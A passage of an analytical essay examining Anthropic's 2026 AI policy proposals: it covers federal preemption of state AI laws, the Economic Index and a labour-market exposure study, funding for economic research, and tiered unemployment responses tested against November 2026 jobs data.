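More seriously, the draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could block a model only in narrow circumstances and with a court's approval. A federal law built from the framework's lightest options can't match its "strongest measures", yet the draft would still have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It also would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With the states excluded, only Congress could have tightened the rules, and Amodei had argued in June that Congress moves too slowly for AI.

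Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the principle but accepted criticism of its wording. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only with "a very strong federal standard". The October 2024 post contains no such condition, and in December 2025 Anthropic was asking for a federal standard no stronger than SB 53. It first called for a very strong federal law in June 2026.

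Cimino argued more convincingly on practical grounds that federal law already overrides the states on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law that leaves the states unconstrained. He promised new wording that would give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz welcomed the retreat but still found the position unacceptable because the draft fell far short of a strong federal standard.

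The draft supports the self-interest reading more than anything in the June framework does. Anthropic had publicly set demanding conditions for preemption, then privately offered Congress a bill with much weaker ones. Amodei says this was a mistake of execution. In his December post he wrote that congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, that the preemption language was too broad, and that he had not read the draft himself because it was never a serious attempt to pass a complete bill. This is plausible, since the draft's findings section is empty and its penalties are left blank. It is harder to accept his claim in the same post that Anthropic has advocated exactly what is in its published frameworks in every setting.

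### A floor instead of a ceiling

Amodei changed the position again, writing that federal preemption should serve mainly as a floor. He said Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or seek to amend them, depending on how well they fit his November proposals.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a ceiling stops them from exceeding it. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. The June clause amounts to a conditional ceiling because once Congress passes a strong enough law, states can no longer add requirements on the functions Congress has taken over. A floor would let states keep adding requirements. It would also fix the clause's main weakness, which is that a federal law could override a stricter state rule that Anthropic's framework lacks.

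A federal law that lets every state go further would also lack the uniformity Anthropic asked for in December 2025, and it would remove much of what Cimino had hoped to trade. Members of Congress who want limits on the states would gain very little from it. Amodei did not explain how he would win their votes, though by saying "mainly" he left himself room to offer them something later.

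## Measuring AI's effect on work and paying for research

In the Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic asked the government to fund better measurement of AI's effects on work and to require AI companies, including itself, to report the kind of data it had so far published voluntarily. It also promised far more money for research than it had given before.

### The Economic Index

For the first Economic Index report, in February 2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Claude matched each conversation to the closest of nearly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that breaks occupations down into tasks. A request for help with a Python error, for instance, might count towards a programmer's task of debugging code. To protect privacy, the researchers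 kept only tasks that appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. About 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in three quarters. In physical therapy, which was at the one-quarter mark, people used Claude for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. The researchers classed 57% of conversations as augmentation, in which a person works with Claude or learns from it, and 43% as automation, in which Claude does the task with little human involvement. By October 2025 Anthropic was reporting that users increasingly handed over whole tasks.

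The method has major limitations. It counts a question about diet as dietitians' work whether it comes from a dietitian or from somebody trying to lose weight. The researchers could not see what people did with Claude's answers, so a user who rewrote a draft afterwards looked the same as one who sent it unchanged. The first report also left out business customers, including those who build Claude into their own software, who are probably the customers best placed to automate a whole job. A count of conversations also can't show whether anyone lost a job or failed to get one.

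### The labour market study

Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, took up that last problem in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). They built a measure called "observed exposure", roughly the share of a job's working time that goes to tasks people already do with AI. A task counts only if earlier research judged that a language model, alone or with extra software, could make it at least twice as fast, and Claude's usage data show enough people using Claude for it at work. The measure gives automated use full weight and augmentation half.

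Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on a task that companies automate with Claude, 20% on a task where Claude only assists, and the rest on tasks done without Claude. The clerk's job has an observed exposure of 50%, with 40 points from the first task and 10 from the second.

Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as a group, but Claude covered only 33%.

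Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, unemployment in the two groups had moved largely in parallel. The economists estimated that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they should have noticed if unemployment among the most exposed had risen from 3% to 6%.

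They did find a possible effect on young workers. Those aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was "just barely statistically significant". Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. The chart of this result first appeared with two labels reversed, and TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected it three days later.

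The measure depends on Claude's own traffic, so a task that workers do mainly with a competitor's model may count as uncovered. The comparison also works only while AI affects some occupations much more than others. If unemployment rose equally for everyone, the method would not attribute the rise to AI. The Economic Policy Framework's main concern is that AI could become a general substitute for human labour, in which case few unaffected workers might be left to compare with.

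Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the project as an early-warning system for white-collar job losses. So far the project has found no clear sign of them. Publishing that result is some evidence against the accusation that Anthropic spreads fear, because a company that only wanted to alarm people could have withheld it.

Anthropic used the study more selectively in June. In the first paragraph of the Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic writes that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations have seen weaker employment growth, citing this study and another led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The statement has support from Brynjolfsson's team, which found lower employment among young workers in exposed occupations. But Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often young people started new jobs rather than employment growth, and the paragraph leaves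 out their main finding, that unemployment had not measurably risen.

### From voluntary figures to a reporting duty

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to modernise the collection of economic data, including the Census Bureau's surveys. An outline of the submission, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, gives as its main example adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, which asks people how they spend their day, and separating personal use from professional use. This would have given the government more information from households without placing new duties on AI companies. None of the nine groups of ideas Anthropic presented in October 2025 was a reporting duty either.

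The June 2026 framework has three proposals on measurement:

- **Statistics.** Congress would give the statistical agencies more money, including sustained funding for surveys about AI.
- **Reporting.** AI labs and other firms, "including Anthropic", would have to report on how they deploy AI and how it affects their workforces.
- **A government unit.** A small team would follow AI through the economy sector by sector, test whether public institutions could absorb a shock, and flag early signs that should prompt a policy response.

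The reporting duty could provide information that neither the Economic Index nor the official surveys can. Suppose an insurance company uses Claude to handle customer complaints and then dismisses half its call centre staff. Anthropic can see the complaints traffic but not the dismissals. The Current Population Survey may record some of the dismissed workers and their old occupation, but it won't show what replaced them. If Anthropic reported the use and the insurer reported the change in staff, a government statistician could connect the two.

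A legal duty to report usage data is the clearest step beyond Anthropic's earlier position on measurement. Anthropic decides which customers to include in its Economic Index, how to sort the conversations and when to publish, and it could stop if the results became embarrassing. A legal duty would remove that choice and extend to competitors that may publish less. Anthropic would probably find the duty easier to meet than a company that has never analysed its traffic this way, but it would also have to give the government data about its own customers' use of AI.

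The proposal is much less developed than the reporting rules in the Advanced AI Framework, which include size thresholds, deadlines and penalties. Anthropic suggests that the new instruments focus on things that can be observed directly, such as how often and how intensively people use AI, and how productive workers are at different levels of adoption. It doesn't say which firms would have to report, how often, or whether the public would see the results. Legislators could satisfy the proposal by requiring either a detailed quarterly return from every large employer or a short yearly questionnaire from a handful of AI companies. Anthropic also doesn't say how much more money the statistical agencies need.

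Anthropic compares the government unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created for the transition after the Second World War. The unit would matter because Anthropic ties its stronger economic policies mainly to the unemployment rate, which doesn't show why people are out of work. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) gave the latest rate as 4.3% when the framework came out. If the rate rose to 10%, the cause might be AI, an ordinary recession or both. Anthropic writes that temporary and lasting job losses call for different responses, so someone would have to distinguish between them.

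Anthropic also wants governments to track wages, underemployment, workforce participation and labour's share of national income, because people can keep their jobs while the jobs get worse. But it gives the unit no power to start a programme, so Congress could ignore a warning from the unit that came while the headline unemployment rate still looked normal.

### From $50,000 grants to $30 million trials

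Anthropic began funding outside economists on a modest scale with the Economic Futures Program, launched on 27 June 2025. The program offered grants of up to $50,000, conferences on policy ideas, and regular releases of usage data. Grant recipients also got $5,000 in Claude credit, and Anthropic expected them to share their findings within six months. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reported that the program would add new research and public data to the Economic Index. That autumn, Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the program.

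| | Total pledged | Size of each award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Program, 2025 | $10m | $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of Claude credit | Short empirical studies; conferences; data |
| Economic Futures Research Fund, 2026 | $200m | Mostly $5m to $30m; nothing under $1m | Large trials and evaluations of policies |
| Claude Corps fellowship, 2026 | $150m at first | $85,000 salary for each of 1,000 fellows | A year's work in a nonprofit organisation |

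The new research fund is 20 times the size of the 2025 commitment, and its smallest grant is 20 times the largest one under the old terms. Anthropic explains in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, that it had found it hard to manage many small grants at once and thought large projects would have more effect. With grants of $5 million to $30 million, the $200 million fund can pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. PhD students could apply for the old awards, but the new ones are open only to universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits.

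The purpose has changed as well. Most of the 2025 grants were for finding out what AI was doing to work. The fund is mainly for finding out which remedies help, and Anthropic concedes in its framework that the evidence on several of its own proposals is mixed. It wants randomised trials, in which researchers assign people or workplaces by chance to a programme and compare them with those left out. It would also pay for pilots and evaluations. Possible projects include:

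- testing different ways of introducing AI at work, some of them designed together with the employees;
- running a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected training programmes to see whether they still work at scale;
- paying people an unconditional income for a long period, and studying their families, wellbeing and use of time as well as their employment;
- offering displaced workers guaranteed public jobs.

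These experiments are expensive and slow. Paying 500 people $20,000 a year for three years would cost $30 million, the top of the fund's usual range, not including the cost of research staff. A three-year trial that began in early 2027 would end in 2030, whereas Anthropic limits its framework's recommendations to AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking researchers to publish findings at set stages, but the labour market could still change before a trial ends.

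The other $150 million funds Claude Corps, which Anthropic describes as a national programme that will train people early in their careers to use Claude and place them for a year with at least 400 nonprofits, such as food banks and veterans' groups. Salaries alone would take $85 million. A nonprofit called CodePath employs the fellows, and another, Social Finance, is to measure the results. The hosts get free skilled help. Anthropic also benefits, because several hundred organisations will have new systems built around its product. Anthropic's pledge for economic evidence is $200 million, about 0.3% of the $65 billion it had raised shortly before, and adding the Claude Corps money to it would overstate that commitment.

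By late 2026 Anthropic had given few signs of spending the research money. In June it said it would soon have news of a first pilot, but the July agenda named none and instead opened the fund to proposals. In late November, Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page still listed the five research priorities but no grant recipients. Anthropic had scheduled the first 100 Claude Corps fellows to start in October 2026, with further groups in March and August 2027.

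### When the company pays for the evidence

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, asked in September how the money might harm the people who accept it. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) called the social sciences "funding-starved", a condition that makes a large offer hard to refuse. The Associated Press had raised a similar worry about the fellowship. The headline of Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, includes the words "The fox can’t guard the henhouse".

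A sponsor can influence a field by choosing its questions, even without interfering with results. To its credit, Anthropic invites research on taxes on computing and automation, including who would end up paying them, although such taxes would fall directly on Anthropic or its customers. However, no project on its list tests direct government limits on the speed of job displacement, even though Anthropic writes in its framework that it would support such limits if unemployment became severe. The closest topic on the list is tax credits for companies that keep their workers.

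The agenda also doesn't explain who will choose the winning proposals or whether Anthropic can object to a publication. Anthropic suggested paying safety evaluators from a common industry fund, and the same arrangement would suit economists whose findings could affect an AI company's taxes.

The dependence on Anthropic's data is harder to avoid. Outside economists can repeat the half of the labour market study that uses the government's survey. For the other half, they have the summary figures Anthropic publishes but not the private conversations behind them. Anthropic admits in the framework that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story", and it made much the same point when it started the Economic Futures Program.

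Anthropic's proposal that every large AI company report its usage to a statistical agency is a better solution than any grant, because economists would no longer have to rely on what Anthropic chose to release. They would still have to trust how each company classifies its own usage, since Anthropic doesn't propose that anyone check the figures.

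## What government should do as unemployment rises

Before June 2026, Anthropic had recommended almost no policies for people who lose their jobs. In the Economic Policy Framework, it proposed measures for each of three levels of unemployment and conditionally supported government rules that would slow the replacement of workers.

### The warning and the first ideas

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He suggested a "token tax", named after the small units of text that models process. The government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it. He admitted the tax was against his own interest, but thought it "a reasonable solution to the problem".

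The nine groups of ideas that Anthropic collected that October were more detailed. American Compass, a conservative policy group, proposed paying employers $10,000 a year to take on trainees. Two researchers outlined a programme for workers displaced by automation, modelled on federal aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, with a budget of about $700 million a year. Anthropic sorted the ideas into three scenarios, from modest effects to dramatic job losses, but gave no unemployment figure for any scenario. It endorsed only faster permits for AI infrastructure and serious study of taxes on AI use.

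### At about 5%: accounts, wage insurance and training

In the first level, which Anthropic calls Tier 1, unemployment is at an ordinary level, near 5%, but people are losing and changing jobs faster than they can easily adapt. The main proposal is a capital account for every American. The federal government already seeds investment accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults starting work, then to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies, whereas the existing ones can hold only index funds.

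Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, because they need years to grow. If the government put $1,000 into an account that earned 5% a year after inflation, the account would hold about $1,280 after five years, slightly less than one week's average private-sector pay, and about $2,400 after 18 years. Anthropic therefore wants to start before any disruption is visible.

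Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks the accounts reinvent redistributive taxation: "If you want to tax, tax." But a later Congress would find it harder to take back shares people already own than to cut a tax-funded benefit. This advantage is small if the accounts are small, and Anthropic doesn't suggest an amount.

Wage insurance would help sooner. The government tops up the pay of people who lose a job and accept a lower-paid one. If a paralegal who earned $60,000 takes a job at $45,000, the gap is $15,000 a year. Amodei describes the policy as paying the whole difference, but the framework would cap the payments and limit how long they last. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax, but says studies in Canada and Germany were "less encouraging". Mowshowitz accepts that the payments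 would reduce unemployment, but doubts that it is always good for people to take jobs they don't want.

Anthropic also recommends multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. It cites research suggesting that such incentives preserve jobs during a shock, but warns that they can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. A company that never intended to lay anyone off could relabel its jobs and claim the credit. Mowshowitz expects it would be hard to stop companies from gaming the credit.

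The evidence for the other three Tier 1 measures varies:

- **Training grants** would fund programmes tied to particular employers and industries. Anthropic calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, but reports significant income gains from shorter programmes of this kind. Mowshowitz considers the evidence on training negative.
- **Occupational licensing reform** would pay states to make it easier to enter licensed occupations, for instance by recognising other states' licences. About 24% of US workers hold a licence or certificate. Anthropic cites a study which found that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a matching benefit.
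- **Job matching** would use AI to connect people with vacancies, drawing on digital records of their skills. Trials of job recommendation systems in several countries found only modest effects on re-employment.

### At about 10%: unemployment insurance and basic needs relief

Tier 2 begins at about 10% unemployment, roughly the level of a severe recession. At that rate, about 17 million people in today's labour force would be out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026.

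Anthropic's priority here is unemployment insurance, which pays people part of their old wages for a limited time after they lose a job. Since 1970 a federal programme has extended the payments in states with high unemployment, but the extensions can start late and unevenly. If a company closes offices in two neighbouring states on the same day, workers laid off in one might get extra weeks of benefits while those in the other get none. Anthropic suggests making the extensions automatic and uniform across states, which would reduce the need for Congress to pass emergency laws in every downturn.

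The usual objection, which Mowshowitz shares, is that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites studies finding that extended benefits during the Great Recession and the Covid pandemic did little to discourage job searches and helped families keep up essential spending. Many of the jobs came back in both cases, so the studies are good evidence about temporary shocks. But if AI permanently eliminates an occupation, longer benefits may only postpone a necessary change of career. Mowshowitz adds that discouraging job searches matters less if the disruption deepens, since there would be fewer jobs to look for.

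Workers in the hardest-hit industries would get further support, such as longer income payments, subsidised retraining and help with moving. According to the research Anthropic cites, intensive career counselling and job search assistance have modest positive effects on earnings. Mowshowitz warns that people who expect aid for specific industries might stay in a declining industry, or even enter it.

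The third Tier 2 measure, basic needs relief, is a monthly payment to displaced workers whose unemployment benefits have run out and to new entrants who have searched for some time without finding a job. People who took jobs in short-staffed fields such as nursing or childcare could receive more. Anthropic cites evidence that households cut their spending sharply when unemployment benefits end, and that other programmes make up only part of the loss.

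How fast the payment shrinks as earnings rise would matter a great deal. For each dollar earned, someone on relief who finds part-time work might lose 50 cents of the payment and pay 20 cents in taxes, keeping only 30 cents. Mowshowitz raises this problem and prefers cash to benefits in kind.

Basic needs relief is also the only income support in the first two tiers that would reach the people Amodei's 2025 warning was mainly about. A graduate who never gets a first office job usually doesn't qualify for unemployment insurance, and has no previous salary on which to base wage insurance and no employer to claim a retention credit. Before unemployment reaches 10%, Anthropic proposes a new capital account, training and better job listings for that graduate. That is little help, given that Anthropic's own economists have found a possible effect of AI on entry-level hiring.

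### Above historical peaks: mostly a list of options

Tier 3 covers unemployment above historical peaks while the economy produces record output. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the unemployment rate. Mowshowitz takes it to mean more than 25%, the level of the Great Depression, but the highest rate since the Second World War was just under 15%, in April 2020. Unemployment of 18% would be Tier 3 only if the threshold is the postwar peak.

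Anthropic would first expand existing programmes. Unemployment benefits would last longer, and over time everyone would receive a similar amount, because it becomes harder to justify basing payments on a salary earned years ago. Anthropic would also raise the caps on wage insurance and pay it for longer. But only people who find a job can collect wage insurance, so expanding it fits awkwardly with Anthropic's warning that some measures could worsen a lasting decline in work by tying income to employment.

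The government would need new revenue because American taxes fall more heavily on wages than on capital. Suppose a company replaces $100 of wages, taxed at 30%, with $100 of profit, taxed at 20%. The government loses $10 when it also has another unemployed person to support. Anthropic names four possible sources of revenue: a higher capital gains tax, broad taxes on consumption, levies on AI use, and taxes on the digital sector that would fund a "digital dividend". The money could pay for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). Other options are a sovereign wealth fund (investments the state owns on the public's behalf), shares for workers in AI companies, and much larger capital accounts.

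Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend any of these taxes or payments. It is more ready to recommend public spending on work such as teaching and care, where there are already staff shortages. Amodei's essay is firmer than the framework on income support. He writes that if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, long-term support for a large part of the workforce "will likely be necessary".

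The 2025 tax idea would raise far too little money for this tier. Paying $1,000 a month to the roughly 276 million Americans aged 16 and over would cost about $3.3 trillion a year. A 3% levy would raise that much only if AI companies took in $110 trillion a year, several times the size of the US economy. A basic income on this scale would need a far higher rate or much broader taxes. Mowshowitz thinks mass redistribution is presumably the only workable answer at this level, and notes that very fast growth would make large deficits easier to sustain. Anthropic is more cautious, and would turn to measures that need no new spending, such as changes to regulation, if job losses came with inflation or a fiscal crisis.

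### What became of the October ideas

| October 2025 idea | Scenario in October | Place in June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grants | Nearly all | Tier 1, recommended | Adopted |
| Tax changes to favour retaining and retraining workers | Nearly all | Tier 1, recommended as a retention credit | Adopted in a different form |
| Closing corporate tax loopholes | Nearly all | None | Dropped |
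| Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Nearly all | None | Left out; not a response to unemployment |
| Aid for workers displaced by automation | Moderate | Tier 2, recommended as sector support | Adopted without a budget |
| Taxes on computing or AI use | Moderate | Tier 3, named only | Moved to a more severe scenario |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Fast-moving | Tier 3, named only | Same |
| Value-added tax | Fast-moving | Tier 3, named only as a broad consumption tax | Same in substance |
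| New revenue structures, such as a business wealth tax | Fast-moving | Tier 3, named only as other taxes | Wealth tax dropped |

The October list did not include the capital accounts, wage insurance, licensing reform, job matching, expansion of unemployment insurance or basic needs relief, nor did it include universal basic income. Anthropic had not previously recommended such measures in its own name, though most of them did not originate with the company. Brookings describes more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on AI use and public wealth funds as ideas already circulating among politicians and scholars.

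Anthropic's June proposals for taxing AI were more limited than its earlier positions might have suggested. In October, it placed taxes on computing and AI use in the moderate scenario, where wages and jobs were measurably falling. It said these taxes could pay for training, and that taxes on AI-driven revenue could pay for aid to displaced workers. In June, it recommended the training and aid at Tiers 1 and 2 but moved the taxes to Tier 3. It also gave no tax rate, whereas Amodei had suggested 3% the year before.

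### Slowing displacement by rule

The framework's most unexpected economic proposal appears in its introduction rather than in any tier's list of measures. Anthropic writes that if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, at the level described in Tier 2, it "would support government regulations and incentives at the firm level" to manage the pace of displacement. It cites economic theory that introducing a new technology more slowly can leave society better off when the technology causes large losses and the government can't compensate the losers well. Every firm would have to follow the same rules, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

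In May 2025, Amodei talked about slowing displacement by teaching workers to use AI in their current jobs. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," he told Axios. In October, Anthropic mentioned that governments might consider taxing automation to offset the harm to displaced workers. Such taxes would also slow automation, but Anthropic did not endorse them or mention direct regulation of companies. Its conditional support for regulation in June 2026 goes further than any of its earlier positions on work.

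It is hard to say how much further, because Anthropic doesn't describe a single rule. Its launch texts are also softer, and neither mentions compulsory limits. The page presenting Amodei's essay and the frameworks mentions only "incentivizing firms to manage displacement gradually". In the essay, Amodei recommends incentives such as wage insurance and retention credits, and argues that the country should readily accept their costs and inefficiencies because growth from AI will probably offset them.

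Limiting how many workers a company can replace with AI may not protect their jobs. Suppose Congress forbids companies to replace more than a tenth of their staff with AI in any year. A call centre with 1,000 employees could cut 100 jobs in the first year. A new company that answers calls entirely with AI has no staff to replace, so the rule doesn't restrict it, and it can undercut the call centre. If the call centre then closes, all its employees lose their jobs anyway. Treating existing employers equally would not solve this. The government would also have to tax or restrict AI work at companies that never employed people to do it, or do the same for services from abroad.

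If the rule applied only from 10% unemployment, it would also come too late, because about ten million more people would be out of work before anyone slowed down. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, overstates the proposal by describing it as conditional support for slowing AI development. Anthropic writes about how fast companies introduce AI and displace workers, and a laboratory could keep training better models while the rule applied.

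### Testing the trigger on November 2026

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar, regularly measured and a direct sign of the labour market's health. Anthropic considers the Tier 1 steps sensible now, without waiting for unemployment to rise, so the trigger matters mainly for the larger measures at 10% and above. Anthropic doesn't say what should happen at 7%, or how long unemployment would have to stay high.

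The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). By that measure, the labour market was moving further from Tier 2. But in the same month employers cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Hourly wages had risen by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought less than a year earlier.

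These facts are compatible because the government generally counts people without a job as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). If a town has a labour force of 1,000 and 60 of them are unemployed, the rate is 6%. If half of those 60 stop looking, the rate falls to about 3%, although nobody has found a job.

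The national figures show a similar pattern. In November 2025 unemployment was 4.6%, according to Industrial Supply Magazine's *Manufacturing, wholesale trade employment remain flat in November* (2025), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 62.5% of people aged 16 and over were working or looking for work. A year later, Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026) put this participation rate at 61.8%. The share of people with a job had also slipped, from 59.6% to 59.3%. Unemployment therefore fell by more than half a point even though a slightly smaller share of people had jobs. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and 59.3% of people had been working, unemployment would have been 5.1%.

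This doesn't show that AI pushed people out of work, since older people retire and the Bureau revises its population estimates every January. Participation and the share of people in work have hardly changed since this January, so part of the yearly fall may come from the revision. Berger (2026) argues in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labour force probably isn't shrinking yet, noting that the share of prime-age adults (usually those aged 25 to 54) with a job was unchanged at 80.7%. Other economists Rainey quotes disagreed widely. One called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want jobs already have them, while another saw an economy with little hiring, little firing and the slowest wage growth in over five years.

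Windfall Trust criticises the unemployment trigger as a late and incomplete measure of the damage. It argues that companies adopting AI may stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and that many of the people affected will leave the labour force, never enter it or work fewer hours than they want. Windfall Trust prefers to track hiring and labour force participation, and notes that a focus on hiring would shift attention away from retention credits, which protect people who already have jobs.

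Anthropic anticipated part of this criticism when it asked governments to watch other signals too, but it sets no threshold for any of them. If AI held pay below inflation for five years while unemployment stayed at 4%, Anthropic's framework would call for closer attention but would not trigger any Tier 2 programmes.

A broader measure would need its own thresholds, because it is always much higher than the official rate. In October 2026, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed, another 6.0 million wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, and 4.8 million worked part-time because they couldn't get full-time hours. Together they made up about 10% of the labour force plus those outside it who wanted work, but this was not a Tier 2 crisis. The share of prime-age adults with a job would probably be a better second trigger, though it would still miss a fall in wages. It leaves out most students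 and pensioners but falls when people of working age give up looking for work, and it would not have raised a false alarm in November.

The forecast behind the framework is Amodei's, and its range of one to five years runs to May 2030. An unemployment rate of 4.0% therefore doesn't refute him, but nothing in the national rate points towards 10% yet. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). He didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, but he conceded that AI which automated innovation itself could change this outlook. On McCrory's forecast, Tier 2 prepares for an event that is unlikely in the near term, which is a reasonable thing for a government to do.

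Anthropic has not yet shown how well that insurance would work. In September it published a model of three possible futures for the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that the model calculates output only from what AI helps companies produce and does not account for whether people who have lost their incomes can still buy it. The model also leaves out policy responses. One of the main purposes of the Tier 2 payments is to keep people spending, so the model can't be used to estimate how much difference they would make.

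### Workers' power, and who would pay

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a research group close to the labour movement, argues that employers' excessive power is the root cause of inequality and unemployment, and that blaming AI distracts from this. It recommends improving social insurance, reducing obstacles to forming unions, and keeping unemployment low. Anthropic agrees about social insurance but proposes nothing to strengthen unions. On the launch page, it promised only to consult them.

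The disagreement depends on how completely AI can replace people. As long as an employer still needs a union's members, the union can bargain over AI, for example by demanding retraining or a share of the savings. If the company can run without them, a strike does it little harm, and taxes and public payments become more important. Anthropic's Tier 3 assumes something close to this second case. The jobs figures so far look much more like the first, where collective bargaining could achieve a good deal that the framework leaves out.

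Some critics of the forecast support part of Anthropic's plan. Edwards, a labour economist whom Platformer interviewed, objects to writing off American workers as permanently unable to work. But she also thinks the country is badly unprepared for mass unemployment and should overhaul unemployment insurance and health care. Those reforms would be useful in any deep recession, whether or not AI caused it.

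Shares in AI companies are more divisive. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told Semafor that she was sceptical of a plan for these companies to give equity to the government, which would distribute the returns. Anthropic's accounts would give shares to individuals, so her objection doesn't apply directly. But both proposals are based on the idea that workers should benefit from AI as owners, and she said that ceding equity had not necessarily been her federation's vision.

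The framework is weakest on who would pay. The headline of an Associated Press report, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (Huamani, 2026), went too far, because Anthropic only listed taxes on AI use as a possibility for Tier 3. The framework names the government as the payer for wage insurance, but gives no cost for any measure at any tier. It suggests funding the capital accounts partly with shares in AI companies, but doesn't specify whether the companies would donate the shares or the government would buy them.

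Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and would help fund the responses it recommends. It named no amount beyond its research grants and fellowships. Windfall Trust concludes that the government would end up paying to deal with the harm from AI automation. It proposes testing Anthropic's commitment by whether the company shares equity with the public when it first sells shares on the stock market. Anthropic had not promised to do so.
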